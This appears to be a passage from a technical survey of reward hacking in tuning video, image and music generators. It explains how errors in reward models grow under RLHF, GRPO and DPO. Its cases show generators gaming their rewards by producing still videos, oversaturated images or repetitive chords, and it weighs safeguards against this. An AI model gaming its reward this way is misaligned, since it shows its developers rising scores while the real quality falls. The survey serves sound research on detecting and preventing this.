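It multiplies each output's original probability by exp(*r*/β), and the constant *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why this is the best:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is fixed and a divergence is never negative, so *J* is highest when π equals π*.

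Suppose a generator can make only clips A and B, which are equally good, but the reward model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.7. Tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.1/β). The table shows how often the tuned generator makes A, depending on how often the original did.

| β | Odds multiplied by | A started at 50% | A started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
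| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

The scoring error is the same in every row. With a weak enough penalty, it turns a one-in-a-hundred output into the usual one.

Tuning on even an accurate reward can reduce the variety of a generator's output. If people prefer clip A to clip B 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry evaluator that has learned this exactly scores A 0.41 higher than B. A generator that was equally likely to make either clip before tuning then makes A 60% of the time if β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, but 98% of the time if β is 0.1, even though people prefer B 40% of the time.

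The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it holds back improvements as well as errors. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) reports that adding the penalty to GRPO typically made the videos look better but worsened their reward scores. The paper attributes this to reward hacking. If so, some of the reward gained without the penalty came from changes that made the videos look worse.

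In practice, training stops well before the optimum, so the number and size of the training steps also limit how much an error in the reward can change the generator.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

GRPO adds another problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because small differences in reward can then count as much as large ones. Four videos with rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four videos with rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get the same advantages, although the gap between best and worst is 300 times smaller. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes this division, in language models, as weighting each group by the inverse of its spread.

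*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" in image generation, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images made from one prompt. Such small differences in score carry little information. TuneJury, for example, did no better than guessing when its scores for two clips were very close.

Random errors partly cancel out because they push the generator in different directions on different prompts, but consistent errors don't. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score of any video with slightly less motion. This makes little difference in a group whose rewards run from 0.1 to 1.0, but it can reverse the order in a group whose rewards differ by 0.003, and GRPO gives both groups the same weight. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) finds that rewards also differ less between outputs as training goes on, which would make groups with nearly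 equal rewards more common.

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), on a video generator from the Chinese company Meituan, describes replacing each group's own standard deviation with the largest one among all the groups processed together. If the two groups above were processed together, the close group's advantages would shrink to between −0.0045 and 0.0045, while the other group's would stay the same. But one group with an unusually wide spread reduces the influence of all the others.

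### Rewards that favour edits without motion

When a user asks an editing system to change a walking person's jacket, the person should keep walking. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested whether rewards for this task drop when the motion disappears. They took 120 edited videos from VE-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings of edits by eight systems, and made three altered versions of each:

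- **Hold-2** keeps every second frame and shows it twice.
- **Hold-4** keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times.
- **Frozen** repeats the first frame throughout.

All versions have the same length. Three of the four candidates are altered, so a reward that ranked them at random would put an altered one first 75% of the time.

The researchers built one of the rewards by combining common metrics for how well an edit matches the instruction, how similar it is to the source video and how consistent it is between frames. The table compares this composite with two evaluators trained on human judgements and with the researchers' own repaired reward. The last column gives Spearman's ρ between each score and people's ratings of the unaltered edits.

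| Score | Altered version ranked first | Original ranked above hold-2 | ρ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 97% | 6% | 0.55 |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% | 11% | 0.09 |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 0.18 |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 0.46 |
| Repaired reward | 0% | 100% | 0.57 |

VideoScore's 80% and VideoReward's 76% are close to chance, so these scores seem mostly insensitive to the damage. The composite and VideoReward's motion score do worse, because they consistently favour the damaged video. The composite still agrees with people's ratings about as well as the repaired reward does, so an ordinary test against human ratings would not have revealed the fault.

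Most of the composite's error comes from its consistency measures. One of them, warping error, uses estimated movement to predict each frame from its neighbour and measures the mismatch. It fell from 33.2 for the originals to 23.4 for hold-2, 16.1 for hold-4 and 0.03 for frozen clips. Without the consistency measures, the composite did better than chance but still ranked an altered version first 62% of the time.

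General models can miss the milder damage too. Claude Opus 4.8 rated videos from another editing system, UniVideo, on a scale from 1 to 7. It gave the originals an average of 5.29 and the frozen clips 3.71, but it gave the hold-2 clips 5.38, slightly more than the originals.

VideoReward had done much better at spotting held frames in *IsoVRBench*, whose copies kept so few frames that they stuttered far more obviously. IsoVRBench's original videos also came from a recent generator, while VE-Bench's editing systems were published in 2023 and 2024. If those systems' edits flicker, holding frames removes some of the flicker along with the motion, which could raise the score.

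Twenty-five paid raters cast 500 votes on 100 pairs of videos, and Li and colleagues left out votes for "about the same". The raters chose the original in 96% of votes against hold-2, 98% against hold-4, and all votes against a version with fabricated motion, in which software moved the first frame's pixels according to the movement in an unrelated video. On these three kinds of pair, the composite agreed with the majority of raters only 32% of the time.

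### What tuning on these rewards did

Li and colleagues then used several of the rewards to tune two systems, UniVideo and CogVideoX-2b. They backpropagated from the reward through the last noise-removal step to adjust a small set of added weights. The table shows the change in the amount of motion. The UniVideo column covers only edits that had real motion to begin with, and "VideoScore" here means its score for consistency over time.

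| Reward used for tuning | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Warping error | −35% | −88% |
| Repaired reward | +1% | +9% |

Tuning on the composite reward that removed most of the motion from UniVideo's edits added some to CogVideoX-2b's. The outcome therefore depends on both the reward's bias and which changes the particular generator can easily make.

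On UniVideo, the CLIP score for how well the edits matched their instructions also rose, by 0.05. A developer who monitored only the reward and this score would have seen both improve and missed that the motion had disappeared.

These figures come from very few videos. The repaired reward preserved more motion than the composite on every video in the subset, and the reported p-value of 0.016 is what six wins out of six would give. CogVideoX-2b's results cover eight videos. Across all of UniVideo's edits, including those with little motion to lose, the composite reduced motion by 28%.

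The researchers also optimised the starting noise of single videos, much as DITTO does for music. Optimising for the composite reduced motion by 55%. Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss of motion, probably because none of the ordinary candidates was nearly still.

Raters saw the altered copies, not the tuned systems' outputs, so their votes don't show whether tuning made the edits worse. Hold-2 and hold-4 make a video stutter, and viewers may have objected to that more than to the loss of motion. A tuned system might instead produce smooth but smaller movements. The votes confirmed that the reward ranks damaged videos wrongly, but the only evidence of damage from tuning comes from an automatic measure of motion.

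### Giving the reward frame differences

The repaired reward starts from an evaluator that Li and colleagues had already trained on about 7,700 edits, each rated by around six people. A simple classifier using this evaluator's internal features separated originals from frozen clips 96.2% of the time, but from hold-2 clips only 52.9% of the time. Even after training on pairs of originals and altered versions, the evaluator still ranked the original above the hold-2 version in only 47% of pairs.

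The researchers therefore gave the evaluator the changes between frames as a separate input. For each pixel, with *x<sub>t</sub>* as its value in frame *t*, the input is

$$\Delta_t=\tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

A frozen clip gives zeros throughout, and hold-2 gives zeros at every second step. The tanh function leaves small changes almost untouched and limits large ones.

Training then combined three parts. The evaluator learned from pairs to score originals above the altered versions. It also learned to score originals above copies with fake motion, made by shifting and rotating each frame at random. A term in the loss kept its scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of the earlier evaluator. The table shows the effect of leaving out each part in turn.

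| Version | Original above hold-2 | Original above fake motion | ρ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fake-motion pairs | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to earlier scores | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The second and third rows show that the evaluator needed both the input and the training pairs. Without the fake-motion pairs, it could detect motion but could not distinguish sensible motion from nonsense, so a generator could have earned reward by shaking the picture.

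The repaired reward also handled some kinds of damage that were not in its training data. In 95% of cases, it ranked the original video above a version slowed to a fifth of its speed with blended frames. It did less well on motion taken from another video, agreeing with the human majority on 77% of pairs. That motion is smooth but wrong for the scene, unlike the random shaking the reward had learned to reject.

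Tuning with the repaired reward preserved the motion, but this does not show that the edits improved. On UniVideo, the CLIP score for matching the instruction did not change. No one compared the edits before and after tuning, so tuning may have preserved the motion partly by changing little else.

### Static clips from LongCat-Video

Tuning a text-to-video generator can also remove motion from its videos. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* says that its generator tended towards static videos when the only reward was HPSv3, a still-image evaluator used to score individual frames. These scores don't measure movement, and moving subjects often blur, so a generator can easily score well by producing still clips of sharp scenes.

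The developers added rewards for motion and for matching the prompt. GRPO calculates each reward's advantages separately and adds them with fixed weights, so a still video can gain on HPSv3 but lose on motion. The motion reward uses VideoReward's design, with further training on the company's own annotations. It scores videos in greyscale because the colour version gave higher scores to particular colours.

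Combining rewards helps only if at least one of them falls when motion disappears. The editing study's score was also a composite, and its consistency measures caused most of the problem. VideoReward's original motion score would have been poor at offsetting them, though Meituan's retrained version may not have the same flaw.

The report shows example frames of both the static clips and the improvement. The frames make the failure easy to recognise, but they don't measure how much motion the generator lost or how viewers would judge the trade-off.

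### MusicRL's gains with listeners

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best human evidence on tuning music generators, and some of the oldest. It used reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty to tune the generator MusicLM on three rewards. The first measured how well the music matched the text, and the second predicted ratings of sound quality. The third learned from 300,000 choices by users of a Google app, who heard two 20-second clips and could give one of them a trophy.

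Raters then compared the tuned versions with MusicLM on 101 prompts, with three raters for each. The win rates leave out ties.

| Version | Rewards | Training steps | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Text match and sound quality | 10,000 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | User preference | 2,000 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | The first two, then user preference | 10,000, then 1,000 | 87% |

The preference reward helped even though it predicted only 60% of users' choices in held-out data. On a sample of 156 pairs, the researchers matched users' choices no more often than the reward did. Much of the reward's 40% error therefore probably came from disagreement between listeners, which does not necessarily push the generator in any particular direction.

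The reward still overstated the improvement. Tuning raised the average score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a rise of 3 predicts that users would choose the tuned music about 95% of the time, but raters chose it only 74% of the time. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the raters were not the app's users and may have heard a version from before the score peaked.

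Longer training lowered some automatic scores. Cideron and colleagues report that training over-optimised the preference reward in under 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise. Over-optimising the preference reward could sharply lower the text-match score. Tuning on sound quality alone raised the predicted quality rating from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5, but after 10,000 steps the preference model began to give the music lower scores.

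The researchers chose which versions to test by checking the scores and listening to the music, so the gains that raters confirmed were those of well-chosen versions. But the published evidence of over-optimisation is that one reward model's scores fell while another's rose.

### TuneJury's three learning rates

*TuneJury* uses a simpler method, expert iteration, to tune the small audio generator FluxAudio-S. The generator makes nine clips for each of 100 prompts, the evaluator scores all 900, and the generator trains on the 90 with the highest scores, without a divergence penalty. The researchers repeat this with three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and use MAD to compare the results with real recordings.

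| Version | Reward | MAD | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.262 | 1.758 | 0.092 | – |
| Learning rate 0.000001 | −0.096 | 2.051 | 0.111 | 67 of 100 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 0.107 | 2.041 | 0.120 | 73 of 100 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 0.154 | 2.427 | 0.116 | 75 of 100 |

The highest learning rate gave the highest reward and the greatest distance from real music. The middle rate gained more than twice as much reward as the lowest at the same distance, so *TuneJury* recommends it. The paper describes the overall pattern of reward and distance rising together as reward exploitation.

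The evidence does not fully support that reading. MAD may be noisy with only 100 clips, and in the same paper's best-of-N test it rose and fell as the number of candidates grew. The tuning experiment also lacks a control trained on 90 randomly chosen clips, which would show how much of the drift comes from the reward and how much from training repeatedly on a few of the generator's own outputs.

When the researchers ran three rounds at the lowest learning rate, the average reward was −0.096 after the first round, −0.222 after the second and −0.427 after the third, below where it started. MAD rose in every round. Because the reward fell, this isn't reward hacking. The researchers suggest that each round selects clips from a generator whose output has already narrowed, and nothing restores the lost variety.

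*TuneJury* also argues that the conflict between reward and distance is evidence that its score captures a real preference, because random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. But a score that measured only loudness could produce the same pattern, because tuning would make the music louder and move it away from the reference recordings, whether or not anyone liked the change. Only listeners could tell the two explanations apart, and none compared the tuned clips with the originals.

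### Why DPO inherits the bias in its pairs

DPO has no separate reward model, but it starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Two outputs for one prompt share the same *Z*, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. With *w* for the preferred output, *l* for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function, the loss becomes

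$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

Training therefore still fits a reward to the pairs, but stores it in the generator's own weights. Anything that consistently distinguishes the winners becomes part of that reward. If people pick the video with less motion 70% of the time, the fitted rewards for the two videos differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β at 0.1, a generator that made both kinds equally often before tuning would make the kind with less motion more than 99.9% of the time at the optimum.

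While developing DenseDPO, Wu and colleagues found that annotators comparing two independently generated videos tended to choose the one with less movement. The original generator made clean videos when little moved, but often produced distorted limbs or flicker when a lot did. The annotators' choices were therefore reasonable, but training on them taught the generator to reduce movement as well as faults.

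The DenseDPO paper compares three ways of tuning a video generator. The first is ordinary DPO, using choices collected for 30,000 pairs of five-second videos, of which about 10,000 had a clear winner. The second uses aligned pairs, in which both videos share the movement of a real video. The third, DenseDPO, adds a separate label for each second. The table gives VBench scores on two sets of prompts that call for movement.

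| Version | Dynamic degree, 419 prompts | Motion smoothness, 419 prompts | Dynamic degree, 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.7% | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6% | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Aligned pairs | 80.0% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| DenseDPO | 84.7% | 97.3% | 85.4% |

Ordinary DPO improved all the other scores that Wu and colleagues report, including visual quality and how well the video matched the prompt. They also cite two earlier studies, on the generators CogVideoX and VideoCrafter2, in which dynamic degree fell after tuning.

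A consistent preference in the labels does more harm than random noise. When the researchers reversed 20% of DenseDPO's labels at random, dynamic degree on the smaller set of prompts fell only from 85.4% to 84.9%, and an evaluator's score for the match with the prompt fell from 0.863 to 0.846. With 40% reversed, that score dropped to 0.782, barely above the untuned generator's 0.770, but dynamic degree was still 84.3%. Random mistakes mostly removed the benefit of tuning, but they did not train the generator to produce still videos.

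Dynamic degree alone can't establish that ordinary DPO removed real movement, because the score also counts flicker, some of which tuning may have removed. People who compared videos for all 128 prompts judged that DenseDPO's had clearly more motion than ordinary DPO's and were about equal in visual quality, consistency and match with the prompt. Unlike the raters in the editing study, they judged videos from the tuned generators. They did not compare either version with the untuned generator, so the evidence that ordinary DPO reduced motion still comes from automatic scores.

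## Limiting reward hacking during tuning

Consistent errors in the reward do more harm during tuning than random ones, so a safeguard has to remove them or stop the generator from exploiting them. Some developers have tried changing the labels and loss used to produce the reward, the reward itself during tuning, or the optimiser. Others rely more directly on people's rankings.

### Pass or fail labels for single videos

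Annotators usually compare two videos made from one prompt, which is hardest when the two are about equally good. For *SoliReward*, annotators instead judged one video at a time, marking it pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match with the prompt. They labeled 250,000 training videos this way.

Five annotators labelled a sample using both pass/fail labels and comparisons. Fleiss' κ was 0.49 for pass/fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons. Raw agreement was 77% and 55%, respectively, but this gap exaggerates the difference because annotators would agree by chance about 55% of the time on pass/fail labels and far less often on comparisons.

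The Bradley-Terry loss needs pairs, so the researchers treated any passing video as preferred to any failing one, even if they came from different prompts. A hundred passing and a hundred failing videos give 10,000 pairs, and a prompt with only one video is still useful. Reward models trained on these pairs were within a point of the accuracy of models trained on pairs from the same prompt.

The method's labels don't rank the videos that pass, even if all eight videos for a prompt do. Mixing prompts could also introduce a bias. Landscapes rarely contain deformed people, so a reward model could learn to prefer videos where people are absent or far away. A generator could then earn reward by making people smaller.

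### Equal scores for equally good videos

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss pushes passing videos above failing ones but doesn't limit the differences among passing videos. The reward model can therefore give some of them much higher scores because of an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to produce. *SoliReward* adds pairs of passing videos and treats them as ties. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a pair is

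$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. TuneJury handles ties in the same way. *SoliReward* leaves out pairs in which both videos fail, because one may be much worse than the other.

Suppose a group has one failing video with a score of −1 and three passing ones with scores of 2, 3 and 5. GRPO gives the top video an advantage of 1.27. If the tie loss moves the passing scores to 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, that advantage falls to 0.63, and the three passing videos get nearly equal advantages. The tie loss doesn't help if every video in the group passes, because GRPO then divides by the tiny spread in the group's scores, which enlarges the differences again.

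The researchers tuned the generator HunyuanVideo with several rewards. Human fidelity is a VBench-2.0 score that averages a person's anatomy, clothes and identity.

| Reward used for tuning | Reward's accuracy | Human fidelity | VideoReward, motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward, motion quality | – | 87.0 | 0.16 |
| *SoliReward* without ties | 77.6% | 86.9 | 0.17 |
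| *SoliReward* with ties among passing videos | 78.3% | 90.0 | 0.33 |
| *SoliReward* with ties among failing videos too | 77.8% | 87.0 | 0.07 |

The three versions of the reward had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs but produced different generators, so this accuracy was a poor guide to the result of tuning. Adding a classification loss also hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered human fidelity to 88.3.

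About four-fifths of the gain from ties among passing videos came from the identity score, which rose from 78.6 to 86.0. The anatomy score, which is closest to the deformities that annotators had marked, only went from 91.5 to 91.6. The identity gain could come from reduced motion, because a person's appearance is easier to keep constant when the person moves less, and *SoliReward* doesn't report the amount of motion. The generator tuned on VideoReward's motion score also scored lower on it than the generator tuned with *SoliReward*'s ties, which suggests that the VideoReward run was not very effective. No people judged the videos from the tuned generators.

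The paper recommends ties only for qualities on which two passing videos are practically equal. Freedom from deformity may be one such quality. Musicality would not be, because songs ranging from competent to superb would all pass, and the tie loss would train the reward model to ignore the difference.

### Updating the reward as the generator changes

A reward model that is accurate on its training data can still fail once tuning moves the generator's output away from that data. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a reward model that scores videos in the generator's compressed format, before they become pixels. This saves computation but gives the generator a more direct way to exploit the reward model's errors. Over 1,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and VBench's imaging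 quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos well above the reference videos in its training data.

Their method, also called CORE, keeps retraining the reward model:

1. The generator makes new videos, and the reward model takes ten training steps. It learns to score a preferred reference video above both the generator's video and a less preferred reference video.
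2. The generator takes one step to raise its score, but only if it is below that of the reference video for the same prompt.
3. Two further terms, which serve as anchors, keep the generator close to the reference videos. One compares their features, and the other continues the generator's ordinary training.

With *s* for the score, the generator's penalty in the second step is

$$\max\left(0,\; s_{\text{reference}}-s_{\text{generated}}\right)$$

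It was zero on 44% of steps, and on those steps a higher score had no benefit for the generator. The table compares CORE with a version that also retrains the reward but has no feature anchor and always pushes the generator towards a fixed high score.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Average of six VBench scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
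| Retrained reward, fixed target, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CORE, step 600, main results | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |
| CORE, step 600, two runs in the appendix | 81.9 and 84.7 | 61.2 and 61.5 | 81.0 and 81.4 |

Retraining alone didn't prevent the collapse, but the relative target helped. In runs with the same starting point and amount of training, dynamic degree was 69.4 with the relative target and 56.9 with the fixed one.

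The evidence for the full method is weaker. The paper's main result matches neither of the full-method runs in its appendix, and those two runs average no better than the untuned generator. CORE's runs also stop at step 600, before the point where the fixed-target run had collapsed, so they don't show whether CORE stays stable longer.

The reference videos may also be a poor anchor. Su and colleagues call them real, but they come from VideoDPO, whose pairs are generated videos ranked by a formula. If the reference videos are generated, CORE ties the generator to other generators' output and an automatic ranking. No human raters compared the results.

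### A discriminator against repetitive chords

Reward hacking can also reduce variety. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays chords to a live melody without knowing the notes to come. Their reward measured how well the chords fit the melody. The model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

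Their remedy, GAPT, adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in a collection of songs. If *D* is the discriminator's estimated probability that a sequence came from the collection, the model receives an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{adv}}=-\ln(1-D)$$

This reward is 0.11 when *D* is 0.1 and 2.30 when *D* is 0.9. Repetitive chords are easy to recognise as generated, so they receive a low reward. A discriminator that became too good would give every sequence a reward near zero, which would leave the model with little to learn from. After a warm-up, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator only when the average reward it gave over the last three updates was above 1.

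The table gives results for melodies from the test set. Fit is the share of time the melody's note belongs to the chord, and variety estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Version | Fit | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 |
| Original chords | 72.7% | 27.9 |

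The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the chords fit less well. Over three training runs, variety averaged 20.9 without it and 25.5 with it, a larger gap than the variation between runs. The variety measure uses embeddings from one of the reward models, but the fit measure doesn't depend on any reward model.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems: the model before reinforcement learning, GAPT, and an earlier system, ReaLchords. They rated GAPT significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept returning to the same two chords. But the musicians didn't try GAPT without its discriminator, and ReaLchords had learned from fewer songs, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

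A discriminator rewards resemblance to a collection of existing music. This helps prevent monotony but can also penalise good ideas that are rare in the collection. FAD has the same limitation because it can't identify music that listeners prefer to the reference recordings.

### Win rates in place of scores

*Pref-GRPO*, which works on images, changes what the optimiser receives. An evaluator compares every pair of images in a group of *G*, and each image's reward is its win rate:

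$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of images in the group that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

Using win rates doesn't stop GRPO from exaggerating small differences when a group of images has a clear order, although the paper presents it as a fix for this. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however small the differences between them, and GRPO gives them the same advantages as it gives any four evenly spaced scores.

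Win rates limit the effect of outlier scores. If four images score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.95, using the raw scores gives the top image an advantage of 1.73 and the other three negative advantages. Using win rates gives the top image 1.34 and the second-best a positive advantage too. A generator therefore gains less from finding a rare feature that the evaluator greatly overrates.

The researchers tested how much of the benefit comes from win rates and how much from the evaluator. On their benchmark of how well images follow prompts, the untuned generator scored 61.3. Tuning on scores from the evaluator UnifiedReward raised this to 63.6, and converting the same scores into win rates raised it to 64.3. Tuning on win rates from an evaluator that compares two images directly raised it to 69.5, so most of the gain on the benchmark came with the change of evaluator. The paper still attributes the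 stability mainly to relative comparison, because win rates reduced a drift towards dark images in its examples.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the benchmark, matched the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 test questions, but people did not compare images from the tuned generators. The method also has not been shown to prevent losses of motion or musical variety. If the evaluator consistently picks still videos over moving ones, still videos will have the highest win rates.

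### Divergence limits, early stopping and combined rewards

GAPT's comparison version already had the usual divergence penalty, along with a bonus for less predictable chords, and still lost about 30% of its variety. However, the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and it measured divergence from a different model that could see the whole melody, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger penalty.

Su and colleagues kept training on the reference videos to limit drift. Without this, tuning on the fixed reward blurred the videos by step 15 and destroyed them by step 100. The continued training prevented this rapid collapse but did not make the reward reliable. In one run, the reward showed no clear rise over 2,500 updates. In the run described above, the reward rose, but the videos lost most of their motion.

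Early stopping might have worked about as well as CORE, at least by VBench scores. The fixed-target run averaged 83.6 at step 300, above both of CORE's appendix runs. But a developer can't tell from the reward when to stop if it keeps rising as quality falls. The right moment also depends on the settings. With a higher learning rate, dynamic degree fell from 70.8 to 16.7 between steps 400 and 450, a change that a developer who checked every 100 steps could have missed.

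Even consistency scores would have been misleading, because they rose as the videos stopped moving. Early stopping therefore needs a separate check of the qualities most likely to suffer, preferably by people, as in MusicRL.

Combining rewards only partly prevented reward hacking in *Pref-GRPO*'s tests. Tuning on the image evaluator HPSv2 alone produced oversaturated pictures and lowered the benchmark score from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised the benchmark score to 61.8 but didn't fully remove the oversaturation. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches the prompt, so strong colours are unlikely to lower it much.

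GAPT shows that the weights matter too. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered the fit from 49.7% to 45.6% without increasing variety. When the researchers removed the simple rules against long silences, repeated chords and invalid output, the model exploited both learned rewards by producing sequences that broke the required format. Restoring only the rule against invalid output fixed this, so a simple exact check can block an exploit that two learned rewards fail to prevent.

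### Tuning songs on people's preferences

The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* describes a system whose developers avoided a learned reward by applying DPO to experts' rankings. They chose about 500 prompts, made four combinations of description and lyrics for each, and generated four songs per combination, for a total of about 8,000. Music experts ranked each group of four. From each group, the developers kept the pair with the largest difference in preference, which gave about 2,000 training pairs.

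Choosing the pair with the widest gap avoids many ambiguous labels, but it uses only one of the six pairs in each group, so the training data contain few of the close comparisons that matter once most songs are good. Because the pairs are fixed, DPO can't keep raising a score by finding new exploits, but it still learns any bias the experts share. The pairs show the generator's faults from before tuning and don't cover new ones that tuning introduces.

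On a preliminary version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for vocal music, the finished system had an Elo score of 1,105, behind only Suno V5.5 and Mureka. The leaderboard uses blind human votes, but these compare complete systems, so they don't measure what the 2,000 pairs contributed. SongBench, one of the automatic tests, isn't fully independent, because the developers used its musicality score to select songs for an earlier stage of training.

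Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, instead used human preferences to train separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and match with the prompt. Separate rewards let a developer see if musicality improves while the words become harder to understand. The scores can still be closely linked, as CMI-RM's were for musicality and text match.

Chen and colleagues first tune WanSong with DPO, which trains the generator at every noise level and can therefore affect a song's overall structure. They then use ReFL, which works backwards from the reward to adjust the generator's weights, but only at low noise levels, where details take shape. They consider ReFL more precise but easier to hack, and use it second so that the two methods complement each other. They report no test of either stage alone and no comparison with the generator before tuning.

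Chen and colleagues' results also depend on which evaluator is used. On SongBench's musicality measure, WanSong and Suno V5 tied at 6.17, and on SongEval's, Suno V5 led by 4.56 to 4.55. On the team's own musicality evaluator, WanSong scored 5.49 and Suno V5 4.18. They argue that their evaluator generalises better because it learned from 80,000 annotated songs, many more than the other two. But they also trained the musicality reward, and any biases it shares with their evaluator would favour WanSong.

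The lyrics are easier to check. WanSong had a pronunciation error rate of 7.4%, compared with 9.9% for Suno V5.5 and 22.8% for Suno V5. The report gives no result for the untuned generator, so these figures don't show that the lyric reward caused the difference. It also includes no listening test of the tuned songs.

### Cost and human confirmation

The safeguards place their costs in different parts of the process.

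| Safeguard | Human labels | Computation | Who judged the tuned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoliReward* | Pass/fail labels for 250,000 videos | Training a reward model once | Automatic scores |
| CORE | No new ones | Ten reward updates per generator step, about 8 GPU-hours in total | Automatic scores |
| GAPT | None for the discriminator | 67 discriminator updates during 1,000 generator updates | Twelve musicians and automatic scores |
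| *Pref-GRPO* | No new ones | 7 seconds of scoring per step instead of 3, with groups of eight | Gemini and automatic scores |
| StepAudio 3 | Expert rankings of about 8,000 songs | No reward model during DPO | Arena voters and automatic scores |
| WanSong | Preferences for three rewards, number not given | Three reward models | Automatic scores |

At 30 seconds per video, labelling *SoliReward*'s training data would take about 2,100 hours. Playing each of StepAudio 3's songs once takes only 400 hours if they average three minutes, but it uses experts' time. A developer can apply *SoliReward*'s evaluator to new outputs, whereas StepAudio 3's rankings cover only the songs that the experts heard. Either set of judgements may need updating when generators change, as with TuneJury's corrections.

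CORE needs little compute partly because its generator is small, with 1.3 billion weights. *Pref-GRPO* compares every pair of images in a group, so its compute grows quickly with group size. Eight images make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120. Scoring took 22 seconds per step with groups of 16, compared with 5 seconds for ordinary scores. Comparing videos or full songs would take longer.

Human judgements support GAPT and StepAudio 3 as complete systems. But for *SoliReward*, CORE, GAPT and *Pref-GRPO*, no one asked people to compare the same generator tuned with and without the safeguard. About 194 independent comparisons would usually detect a 60% win rate. For short clips, they would cost about $78 at the MusicPrefs rate of $0.40 per comparison.
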